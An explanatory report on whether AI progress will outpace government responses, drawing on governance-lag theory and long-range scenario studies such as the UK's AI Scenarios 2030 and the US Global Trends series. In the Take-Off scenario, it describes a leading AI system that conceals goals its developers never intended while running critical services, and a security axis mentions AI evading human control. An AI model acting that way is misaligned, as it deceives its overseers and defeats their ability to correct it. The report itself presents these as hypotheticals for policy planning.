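# Can AI Progress Outrun Governance? How Long-Range Geopolitical Forecasts Treat the Question

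## What it means for AI to outrun governance

Artificial intelligence outruns governance when its abilities and uses change faster than public institutions can respond. Many studies of world politics in the 2030s and 2040s, published by governments, armed forces and research institutes, treat how fast AI will advance and how well institutions will adapt as two of the largest unknowns. Sociologists and lawyers have argued for a century over why rules lag behind technology, and much of the vocabulary in the present debate comes from them.

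AI can change by gaining new abilities or by being used more widely, and either change can create a need for rules. New abilities usually appear first in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A model that writes working malware concerns a government from the day a company releases it. Wider use is called diffusion, a term that for frontier AI also covers the spread of the ability to build it. Face recognition would become a new problem if every shop installed it, even if the technology had hardly improved in years.

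Governance lag is the time between a change in AI that calls for a public response and an enforced response to it. It is easy to date the end of the lag too early, because governments announce measures long before they carry them out. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots and other machines that join AI to a physical body, Liu (2026) treats the lag as over when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is still a little generous, since a regulator can open a review and close it years later without changing anyone's conduct. Liu also points out that a government may respond promptly to every deployment it knows about and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of them.

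### Governance capacity

Governance capacity is the ability of public institutions to notice a change, understand it, decide on a response and enforce it. A government can be strong in one of these and weak in another. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, makes its main distinction between knowledge and control. Knowledge covers what the risks are, which activities affect them and how. Control combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

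Official statistics can obscure gaps in knowledge. The number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide reached 177 in 2024. Liu points out that this figure does not show which tasks the robots took over or whether they run on general AI models. A labor ministry could track its rise for years and learn very little about how work was changing.

An agency can understand an AI problem and still lack clear legal authority to regulate it. In the United States, Congress passes broad statutes and agencies write the detailed rules under them. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission, which already has some power to issue rules against deceptive advertising that uses AI. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.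 The institute expected that overturning the doctrine would make it harder for agencies to regulate AI with new rules based on old statutes. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2024, so an agency may now lose in court if the statute doesn't clearly authorize its rule.

Capacity to govern also depends on staff and money, so the speed of lawmaking alone is a poor measure of it. American states are the country's quickest AI regulators because they have short legislative cycles, can run pilot programs and can write expiry dates into their laws. But the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organization, notes that they must implement those laws without the AI expertise typical of federal agencies or large private employers.

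Enforcement comes last in the sequence and is often the weakest part. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) discusses an index of AI governance in more than 40 countries and observes that some have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement. The problem is worse between states. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges that most international institutions lack the enforcement mechanisms to constrain governments or AI companies, and that the United Nations generally cannot override sovereign nations on technology.

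These parts suggest that counting AI laws would be a bad way to measure how well a government is keeping up. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) makes the related complaint that most effort in the field goes into the substance of the rules, and too little into the legal machinery that generates and implements them. One of her examples is a registration regime for frontier models. A register limits nothing by itself, but a government could use it to find out who is building what, which is information any later rule would need.

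### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave an early and influential account of what he called "cultural lag." He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. Machines, factories and goods make up the material culture. Some laws, customs and institutions form what he called the adaptive culture, through which people adjust to material conditions. When the material culture changes first, there is a period of maladjustment until the adaptive culture catches up.

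Ogburn's simplest case was American forestry. Clearing and burning trees made sense for a small population with more forest than it could use. It no longer made sense by the decades after the Civil War, but serious conservation policy began only around 1904. Ogburn put the lag at a quarter of a century or more, but acknowledged that this estimate was imprecise. Measuring a lag requires dating both the response and the moment when the old arrangement stopped working, and the second date is often a matter of opinion. He also warned that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, since many proposed reforms are bad. Both cautions apply to AI, where people disagree about whether a given development calls for a public response.

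In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, stated the problem more precisely as the "dilemma of control." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harmful effects to justify it. In Collingridge's words, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later the effects are plain, but control has become expensive and slow.

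Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have predicted smog or the problems with leaded gasoline. Decades later the harms were well known, but roads, suburbs, jobs and fuel supply all depended on the car as it was. He advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply.

Croy objects to this advice because keeping a technology correctable costs money, and someone who cannot foresee the harms cannot judge how much to spend. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because foresight comes in degrees. In 1990 analysts could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the gasoline one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports him with historical evidence. Industrial democracies did clean up polluting cars, though only after putting millions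 of them on the road. Control has worked best when a technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, even if the technology itself is new.

That record offers little reassurance about AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as weakly defined technologies, where a single name covers many activities with different risks. Rules for such a technology easily cover the wrong activities, and developers can avoid a fixed legal boundary by making small changes to what they do.

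The "pacing problem" is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. The phrase gained currency through a research project at Arizona State University and the resulting book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). The problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma, which could trap regulators even when a technology developed quite slowly. Marchant argues that the rates of technological and institutional change have moved in opposite directions, with computing power and biological knowledge growing exponentially while American legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. The reasons for that slowness span the whole process, from the first detection of a problem to the last court appeal.

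### Three ways to be outrun

Sometimes a rule takes effect only after the AI it covers is already in use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Liu records that, after amendments in 2026, the main requirements for such uses apply only from December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law from August 2, 2028. An employer that screens applicants with AI in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. How much this delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime and on whether other law, such as anti-discrimination law, covers the same harm.

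In other cases a rule is in force but fits an earlier technology. Marchant and colleagues describe regulations that address a "snapshot" of a technology that has since changed. Unemployment support is a good AI-era example because governments designed it around job loss. Liu describes a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while people still pick, pack and check. The workers' hours and wages may fall, but they don't qualify for help because nobody loses a job on any particular day.

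A rule can also be timely and well drafted and still go unenforced. Suppose an American state requires companies to test their hiring algorithms for bias but employs nobody who can evaluate the tests. Companies would file their reports, and the state would store them without knowing whether the tests were sound. The staffing gap that the Federation of American Scientists describes makes this a realistic prospect.

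These failures need different solutions. A legislature that passes laws twice as fast will have fewer late rules, but it may also pass more laws that its agencies cannot apply.

### Steady lags and growing lags

A long lag can be steady or growing. If governments always need about three years to respond to a new development, companies and citizens can plan around the delay. A growing lag is more serious, because each response takes longer than the last and problems pile up. The philosopher Peter French, in his foreword to the book by Marchant and colleagues, warns that a lag left to increase would grow exponentially until law became an irrelevant antique. He offers no measurements to support this, and the history of pollution control suggests otherwise, since rules fell behind and then caught up.

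Even a steady lag between when a response is needed and when it takes effect can leave a widening gap if the technology speeds up. A common measure of AI capability is the task horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes about half the time. If the lag is *L* and the measure's doubling time is *d*, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during the lag. With a three-year lag and a doubling time of one year, that factor is 8. If the doubling time falls to six months, the factor rises to 64, although the government is no slower than before. The factor shows how far the systems in use may have moved from those the lawmakers had in mind, but it doesn't measure harm, which need not grow in step with capability.

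### Forecasts, scenarios and the year 2035

People often call any study of the long-range future a forecast. Strictly, a forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is by a given date, such as a 30 percent chance of a binding AI treaty by 2035. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, normally given without a probability. Comparing many forecasts with what happened can reveal that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but scenarios without probabilities cannot be tested this way.

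The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) explains why planners use scenarios. Most forecasting models project past trends forward, perhaps with high, medium and low assumptions about economic growth. These projections depend on the system as a whole continuing to work as it does now, so they become less reliable further into the future. Scenario writers allow the system itself to change. Officials can then test a policy against several different futures and see where it fails.

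Scenarios are built from drivers, the forces that a study takes to shape the future it describes, such as technology, demography or climate. Some drivers are important but fairly predictable. Most people who will be over 65 in 2035 are already alive, for example, so an aging population can appear in every scenario. A critical uncertainty is a driver that the study's participants judge both highly important and highly uncertain, and it distinguishes the scenarios from one another. Writers usually turn it into an axis of uncertainty, a scale between two plausible extremes. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) illustrates this with two axes, one for whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and one for whether nations are open or closed. Crossing them gives four worlds. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide to the method, acknowledges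 that the resulting worlds tend to be exaggerated versions of the present.

Someone planning for 2035 cannot judge how far AI will outrun governance from the speed of AI or the speed of institutions alone. In a country where AI capability doubles every six months and the government takes a year to respond, capability grows fourfold before a response takes effect, by the formula above. The growth is the same in a country where capability doubles every two years and the government takes four years to respond. A longer lag also gives a government fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035, a government could complete six successive rounds of response at eighteen months each, but only two at four years each.

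History offers some loose support for comparing the two speeds. Liu argues that rapid economic change becomes destabilizing when institutions fail to adjust as quickly, and cites Weimar Germany, where unemployment rose from under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. He calls institutional lag one of several causes in that case, alongside budget constraints and an already fragile political order.

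The comparison matters most where damage is hard to reverse. Air pollution clears once the rules catch up, so a country can recover from regulating late. Late rules help less with systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through shared or connected systems and disables much of the whole. If banks, power grids and hospitals all came to rely on the same few AI models and a common fault brought them down, a rule that arrived two years later would protect only what people had rebuilt.

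## How a scenario study turns AI progress into a critical uncertainty

Whether AI will outrun governance depends on how fast each moves, and planners know neither speed. A scenario study turns each unknown into a scale, chooses a few combinations of positions on those scales, and describes the world that would go with each combination. Some of the many judgments researchers make along the way determine what the finished scenarios can show about governance.

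### From drivers to axes

The Government Office for Science sets out the usual procedure in its toolkit. Workshop participants list the drivers they think will shape their subject. They consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental drivers so that they don't miss a whole category. They word each driver as a change with a direction, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy." Then they place every driver on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome.

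A driver's place on the grid determines how officials should treat it. They should act now on drivers that are important and fairly certain, and consider building scenarios around those that are important and uncertain. Uncertain drivers of little importance are worth watching in case they become more important, and certain drivers of little importance can wait.

AI progress belongs in two places on this grid. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first British set of AI scenarios, lists the continued improvement of frontier models among the more certain drivers. Larger models trained with more data and computing power had generally been more capable. The experts expected this to continue for at least a few years, but they were unsure which abilities would arrive and when. The study therefore assumes that AI will improve, even in its slowest scenario, and treats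 the pace and breadth of that improvement as the critical uncertainty.

The next step is to turn the uncertainty into an axis by describing two plausible extremes. Their wording sets the range of futures the study can contain. In the first British set, the low extreme for AI capability in 2030 was gradual improvement, with systems that respond to a request under human oversight and then wait for the next one. The high extreme was an early form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. It could act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals.

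### Two axes or many

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is the two-by-two matrix. The Government Office for Science advises starting with at least ten critical uncertainties, sorting them into two groups and turning each group into one broad axis. Its example is a project on how British society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its carbon emissions. One axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and institutional trust. Each axis combined several narrower questions, such as whether businesses would follow emissions rules or work against them. Participants spend up to two hours describing work, politics and daily life in the four resulting worlds, and name each one. The names in this project included "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society."

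A similar matrix could compare how fast AI advances with how fast governments respond. The table shows how much AI capability grows before a response takes effect, for two doubling times and two governance lags.

| | Government responds in one year | Government responds in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every two years | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Capability doubles every six months | 4 times | 256 times |

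The worlds furthest apart are the one with slow AI and a quick government and the one with fast AI and a slow government.

The method works only if the two axes are reasonably independent. The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios* asks teams to choose two drivers that do not overlap in scope or effects. If fast AI always made governments slow, and slow AI always made them fast, two of the four worlds above could never happen, and the other two would differ only on a single scale from comfortable to alarming.

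Two axes are also too few for many questions about AI, since the effects of a powerful system depend on who can use it, how safe it is and what people let it do. General morphological analysis can handle more variables. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes it as a way of modeling problems that are hard to quantify. Analysts give each variable a short list of possible values, then take one value from every list to form a candidate future. Seven variables with six values each give 279,936 candidates, too many for anyone to read.

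Analysts get around this by checking whether each pair of values could coexist. Seven variables with six values each give only 756 pairs, and rejecting one pair removes all 7,776 combinations that contain it. Ritchey reports that this stage can cut a typical set of combinations by 90 or even 99 percent. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* applies the technique to defense planning, aiming to cover the whole range of possible outcomes in a field before choosing scenarios from it.

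The method is weakest where analysts decide which pairs to reject. Some pairs are contradictions in terms and can be removed safely, but others only strike the analysts as very unlikely or conflict with a norm they want to uphold. Ritchey urges analysts to keep an open mind about combinations that at first look impossible or weird. Rejecting pairs too readily is a serious concern with AI because a panel convinced that rapid progress rules out international cooperation would delete the futures in which governance keeps up, and a reader who saw only the final scenarios would not know that anyone had considered them.

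The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its reasoning when it applied the method to advanced AI. Its team reduced 25 variables to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The team rejected futures in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race before AI can automate AI research. This relied on a debatable guess about politics, that neither government would make AI an urgent security priority without the rapid gains such automation brings. The team also left out futures in which anyone can download a very powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. A reader who counted the team's scenarios to estimate the chance of misuse would therefore get too high a figure.

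### The British AI scenarios

The UK government has now built two sets of AI scenarios for 2030 with a mixture of workshops and morphological analysis. For the first, in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. They began with 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones:

- capability
- ownership, access and constraints
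- safety
- level and distribution of use
- geopolitical context

Taking two extremes for each of the five critical uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The team checked every extreme against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, rather than most likely. The office called using only the extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that was necessary to reduce the number of combinations, and it restored the detail when it wrote the narratives.

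The replacement is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
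| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolize frontier AI | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades human control; malicious use is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended; malicious use is rarer and less severe |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs throughout the economy and daily life, with wide autonomy |
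| Labor displacement | AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI replaces large numbers of workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over powerful and militarized AI drives fragmentation and conflict | Competition persists, but nations agree on shared standards for governing AI |

The scores cover only the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than mid-2026 systems, and a security score of 5 still means some malicious use remains.

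The five scenarios assume three different rates of AI progress. In two of them, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, though it can finish some jobs that would take an experienced person days. In Slow Burn, organizations use this AI cautiously and disruption is mild. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models come close to the best private ones, which spreads the economic benefits widely but also helps criminals and hostile states.

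Two more scenarios assume that progress continues at roughly its recent rate. By about 2030, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can work alone on projects that would take someone a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of this work and the labor market adapts. In Transformation Economy, employers hand whole projects to AI and unemployment rises to recession levels.

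Take-Off is the only scenario in which progress accelerates sharply. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired goals its developers did not intend, and it conceals them while running critical services.

| Scenario | Capability | Global cooperation | Security | Distribution and access | Adoption | Labor displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
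| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers are rough judgments. For example, the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the narrative but a 2 in an annex that compares it with its predecessor.

### Equal capability, opposite cooperation

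Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and the office describes what AI can do in them in almost the same words, but they score 5 and 1 for cooperation, the two ends of the scale. The two slow scenarios have the least capable AI, yet neither scores above 3 for cooperation. The experts evidently thought that the pace of AI progress only partly determines how governments respond. If they are right, a forecast of AI capability in 2030 is not enough to predict how well states will manage it, and slowing AI down would not by itself produce agreement among them.

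This finding reflects what informed people consider plausible. It does not measure how often fast progress and strong cooperation would occur together. None of the five scenarios has a 5 for both, but that does not rule one out, because five scenarios cannot cover every combination and the Government Office for Science did not intend them to.

In the first set, the slowest scenario had the highest cooperation score, a 3, and the four scenarios with more capable AI scored 1 or 2. This link between faster AI and weaker cooperation came at least partly from the selection, because the Government Office for Science had deliberately excluded any largely favorable future. The office added Augmented Growth, the one wholly new scenario in the 2026 set, to give a more balanced picture. Without it, the 2026 set shows the same pattern, with cooperation at 3 and 2 in the slow scenarios and at 1 in the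 faster ones. The evidence in these studies that faster AI need not mean weaker cooperation therefore depends heavily on one scenario.

Governments do not keep up with AI progress even in Augmented Growth, the scenario with the highest possible score for cooperation. Allied countries agree on safety standards only after dangerous incidents alarm them. Compliance outside the alliance is partial, and inspectors struggle to confirm it. Governance lag ends when a response is enforced, so by that test the lag has not ended by 2030.

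### Are the axes independent?

In its glossary, the Government Office for Science defines axes of uncertainty as factors that should be independent of each other. In an annex to the same report, it writes that technical safety and governance measures tend to lag behind capability, and that the lag may grow as capability improves faster. It also links higher capability to arms races, though it allows that higher capability might push countries to cooperate. In its narratives, the office also generally assumes that people will use more capable AI more widely.

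The variables are connected throughout the design. The Centre for Future Generations tried harder to avoid such connections, and dropped both the number of AI users and job losses from its core variables because they depend so much on what AI can do. The British team had a practical reason to keep both, since government departments have to plan for unemployment whatever causes it, and AI's effect on jobs does not follow mechanically from its use. The Augmented Growth scenario, for example, scores 4 for adoption but only 2 for labor displacement. The first set of scenarios could not have shown this difference, because it treated use and job losses as parts of one uncertainty. The 2026 team separated them after reviewers objected.

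Dependence between variables is less of a problem in morphological analysis than in a two-by-two matrix. The method compares values in pairs because variables constrain one another. It requires only that the variables be distinct and that the combinations it keeps be consistent. A world with quickly improving AI and strong safeguards is consistent, even if it is hard to reach.

The office gives no probabilities, so readers may assume each of the five scenarios has a one-in-five chance. Augmented Growth should get a lower probability if governance falls further behind as AI speeds up. The scores barely reflect the tendency described in the annex. The two scenarios in which progress continues score 5 and 4 for security, while the two with slow progress score 4 and 2. Take-Off is the only scenario in which faster AI comes with much weaker security.

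### Why the scenarios leave out British policy

The British scenarios deliberately contain no new UK government policy, so that officials can use them to test proposals. In the exercise that the Government Office for Science recommends, a separate group for each scenario accepts it as given and decides whether a proposal is robust, redundant or in need of modification. Participants may not alter the scenario to help the proposal succeed. Proposals that work in every scenario can go ahead, while those that work only in some become contingency plans or go back for redesign.

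Suppose the proposal is to make every developer of frontier AI register with the British government. In Transformation Economy, two American companies build the leading systems, so registering them would cover most frontier development, provided Britain could persuade them to sign up. In Open Frontier, developers in many countries compete at the frontier and anyone can modify the models they release. The register would miss a lot, and officials would have to change the proposal, perhaps to cover the companies that deploy the models. They could not learn this from a scenario that already included a successful register.

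Because the scenarios leave out policy, they cannot serve as predictions of how well Britain will govern AI. The Government Office for Science said of its first set that it would be implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, and acknowledged that leaving policy out made every scenario difficult. Citing these futures as evidence that institutions will fail treats an assumption of the exercise as a finding.

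The rule is also hard to apply consistently. The safety standards in Augmented Growth come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group to which the UK belongs, so British ministers must have made some commitment. The rule does not restrict foreign governments. In Take-Off, for example, the American government takes a share in controlling the most advanced systems. As a result, the scenarios show other states adapting to AI while Britain mostly does not, which is slightly odd.

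### The missing axis

None of the six axes measures how fast institutions adapt. Different axes cover parts of governance, with international standards under cooperation, human control of AI under security, and legal limits on its use under adoption. Each of these describes a condition in 2030, but not how long governments took to reach it. Two countries could have the same safeguards that year even if one adopted them before dangerous systems arrived and the other did so after three years of damage.

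The first set came closer, with a safety axis that ran from reliable safety systems that "keep pace with developments" to ones that develop more slowly than AI. This direct comparison of speeds concerned technical safeguards more than laws or agencies. The security axis that replaced it in 2026 describes how controllable and secure AI systems are, without comparing speeds.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving institutional speed out. Officials use the scenarios to work out how government should respond, and an axis for the speed of that response would partly answer the question for them. It would also double the combinations of extremes from 64 to 128. The Centre for Future Generations did make one institutional response a core variable. It asked whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, would adopt binding limits on the most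 powerful AI. But a yes-or-no variable cannot show whether the limits come before a crisis or years after it.

Departments can adapt the framework, as the Department of Health and Social Care has done. It kept the British scenarios' structure but assumed highly capable AI, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. According to the Government Office for Science, the department saw its strategic question as how the country deploys AI, governs it and captures its value. It redefined the security axis as whether governance frameworks could manage the risks without making the country less competitive.

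This moves attention from the speed of AI to the quality of the institutions around it, which suits an organization with no influence over frontier research. It also removes a useful test, because the department left out both scenarios that could have exposed the risk of relying on continued progress. A hospital system that reorganizes itself around highly capable AI would be in difficulty if progress stalled in 2028.

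### Foresight has a lag too

The experts built the first set quickly to inform the international AI safety summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025, about 17 months after the summit. The replacement appeared on June 15, 2026, less than 14 months after publication.

The Government Office for Science had warned that parts of the work might soon become dated and that it might have missed evidence or perspectives because of its rushed schedule. The Centre for Future Generations also had trouble keeping its scenarios current. It needed eight months to get from the first versions to the final ones, and had to revise them to account for an American election and strong new open models from China. It found that the expected course of AI could change substantially in even a month or two.

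Some of this delay is time spent improving the scenarios. Thirteen government bodies took part in workshops for the 2026 update, and reviewers from universities, research institutes and AI companies critiqued the work. Departments also need scenarios that stay the same long enough to plan with, and two ministries could hardly compare results if the office rewrote them every month. The office tried to keep the new scenarios from becoming outdated quickly by describing broad outcomes, such as the kinds of work in which people still outperform AI, and avoiding predictions about particular models.

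It also kept 2030 as the end date. The Government Office for Science's toolkit recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20, but the 2026 scenarios reach only four and a half years past publication. A short horizon makes sense when the technology is changing so quickly, but it is less helpful to someone planning for 2035. That reader gets a few paragraphs on the outlook to 2040 for each scenario and a warning that outcomes that far ahead are much more uncertain.

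The revision lets readers check the 2023 scenarios against events, a benefit the Government Office for Science may not have intended. Even without probabilities, the extremes of an axis show what was considered plausible, and events can fall outside that range. In 2023 the low extreme for AI in 2030 was a system limited to answering requests. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so AI had passed the low extreme more than three years early. The new low extreme is higher, so capability scores in the two sets are not comparable, because a 1 in the new set describes much stronger AI than a 1 in the old.

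In less than three years, the office raised its expectations of AI but became less optimistic about the best plausible outcome for cooperation. In 2023, that outcome was a world with less conflict, in which countries shared resources and aligned their regulations. In 2026, it was agreement on common standards while strategic competition and the militarization of AI continued. Some of the difference may be wording, and one revision by one office is weak evidence.

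## Where forecasts of the 2030s and 2040s place AI and governance

The British scenarios make the pace of AI progress a critical uncertainty because AI is their subject. Most long-range studies of world politics have a different subject, usually which states will be powerful and whether the institutions they share will survive. These studies can treat the speed of AI progress as a critical uncertainty, as a background trend common to every scenario, or as a result of other events in the story, or they can leave AI out. The same choices apply to how fast institutions adapt.

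The most useful study of whether AI will outrun governance would vary the speed of both AI progress and governance, but few general studies do. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign-policy experts about frontier AI and its governance together, but their survey was designed specifically to study AI.

### Global Trends, 2012 and 2021

The best-known series of this kind came from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. Starting in 1997, it published a *Global Trends* report for each incoming or returning administration, covering the next 15 to 20 years.

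The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*, published in 2012, separated "megatrends," which the council expected in any scenario, from "game-changers," whose course was far less certain. A game-changer is close to what this report calls a critical uncertainty. Governance and new technology were both game-changers. The council used the term "governance gap" for the question of whether governments and institutions could adapt fast enough to harness change instead of being overwhelmed by it.

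That is nearly the pacing problem, but the council meant much more than technological change. Power was spreading to more states and to groups outside government, so more parties had to agree before anything could happen. The governance gap is also broader than governance lag, because an institution with a large enough gap may never respond, rather than just respond late.

In 2012, the council asked whether technological breakthroughs would arrive in time to raise productivity and ease the strain from scarce resources, climate change, chronic disease and aging populations. It was concerned that technology would advance too slowly, the opposite of today's concern that AI will outrun governance.

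The 2021 edition places AI and governance differently from earlier editions. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* lists technology, demographics, the environment and economics as "structural forces" that can be known or forecast to some extent from existing conditions and patterns. The council's *Scenarios for 2040* builds five futures from three other questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize.

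In three of the five futures, global challenges gradually worsen and the rivalry between the United States and China dominates. Democracies revive under American leadership in one, China leads without dominating in another, and both countries prosper while competing in the third. The other two futures follow severe shocks. In Separate Silos, globalization breaks down and countries retreat into economic and security blocs. In Tragedy and Mobilization, environmental disasters set off revolutionary change from below.

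None of these scenarios is defined by how fast AI advances. AI's pace could affect how severe the coming challenges are, which is one of the questions behind the scenarios, because the council counted disruption from new technologies among those challenges, along with disease, climate change and financial crises. But the challenges can be severe at any pace of AI progress, so the scenarios can't show what faster AI would change.

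In 2012 the National Intelligence Council left open whether institutions would keep up, but its *Global Trends 2040* (2021) judged that the mismatch between the world's challenges and institutions' ability to respond was likely to grow. The council had reason to think so, having studied the problem with a European partner in *Global Governance 2025* (2010), which drew on meetings in cities from Beijing to Pretoria, and having since watched governments struggle with a pandemic. CBS News highlighted the 2021 report's similar judgment about domestic politics, that societies may want more than their governments are able or willing to provide.

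In its review of trends, the council took the view that institutions will be overstretched. Its five scenarios all assume this and differ in how states cope.

### The end of the series

There will be no 2025 edition. On August 20, 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told staff that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the reports. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), the closure was part of a reorganization that would leave her office with about 1,300 people, down from nearly 2,000 in February.

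Gabbard's office gave its reasons in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. Her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it violated professional analytic standards to promote a political agenda, which the office said ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

Poor analysis would be a good reason to send a draft back. Disagreement with the president's priorities is a separate complaint and not an analytical fault, since a forecast can be awkward for a government and still be right. The office gave no example of a broken standard, and outsiders can't check whether one was broken without seeing the draft.

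Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays former officials' comments to *The New York Times*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had pursued a political agenda and said ending it might leave the country unprepared for threats such as climate change. Other former officials thought the real objection was to the climate material, because it got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels.

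QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* defends the reports by citing their early warnings of pandemics and increased migration. ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* notes that the 2017 edition raised the risk of a global pandemic and the economic disruption it could cause. But in 2021 the council admitted that earlier editions had lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be. That record suggests the series was better at identifying dangers than at judging their scale, though identifying them still helps a government decide what to watch.

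For AI, the main loss is the chance to compare forecasts from before and after chatbots spread around the world. The last edition appeared in March 2021, about 20 months before the release of ChatGPT. A 2025 edition would have shown whether the same institution still placed technology among the more forecastable forces, and whether it restored AI or governance to the list of open questions.

Restarting the series would be difficult. According to Straight Arrow News, each report took months of work under the outgoing administration and came out soon after the new one took office. Unless the present administration changes its mind, a president who takes office in January 2029 will not inherit a draft.

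Governance capacity starts with noticing change, and the United States has cut back one of its public efforts to do this. ODNI also told its research agency to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. Analysts elsewhere in government may still look decades ahead, but other countries, companies and voters cannot read their classified work.

### AI as a cause of weaker government

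The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a looser approach than the council in *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* (2025). One of its offices drafted three short scenarios, then asked experts to add comments, objections and alternative outcomes beside the text. Each scenario follows the consequences of a single change, without using axes.

AI plays no part in two of the CSIS forecasts. *China Stalls* is about debt, a burst property bubble and an aging population. In *U.S. Global Leadership Falters*, Washington pulls back from much of the world because many voters think foreign commitments have cost too much and because the budget is badly out of balance, with $7.3 trillion of planned spending in 2025 against $5.5 trillion of receipts. The United States pays just under a quarter of the United Nations system's expenses, so a pullback would quickly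 affect international bodies and could shrink governance capacity for reasons unrelated to AI.

CSIS's *Trust Fails* is the scenario driven by technology. Its premise is that digital records have made it easy for strangers to trust one another. A buyer can pay a seller on another continent because both expect the transaction to go through and the platform to punish cheating. Deepfakes, forged records and automated disinformation could undo that trust. If an intruder alters a few entries in a government's employment database, every other entry becomes suspect.

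Citizens who can't tell true reports from false ones then lose confidence in public institutions. Governments with less support at home find it harder to cooperate abroad, especially on complicated regulation. If one state suspects another of using technology to weaken it, the two may retaliate against each other, which makes agreement even harder.

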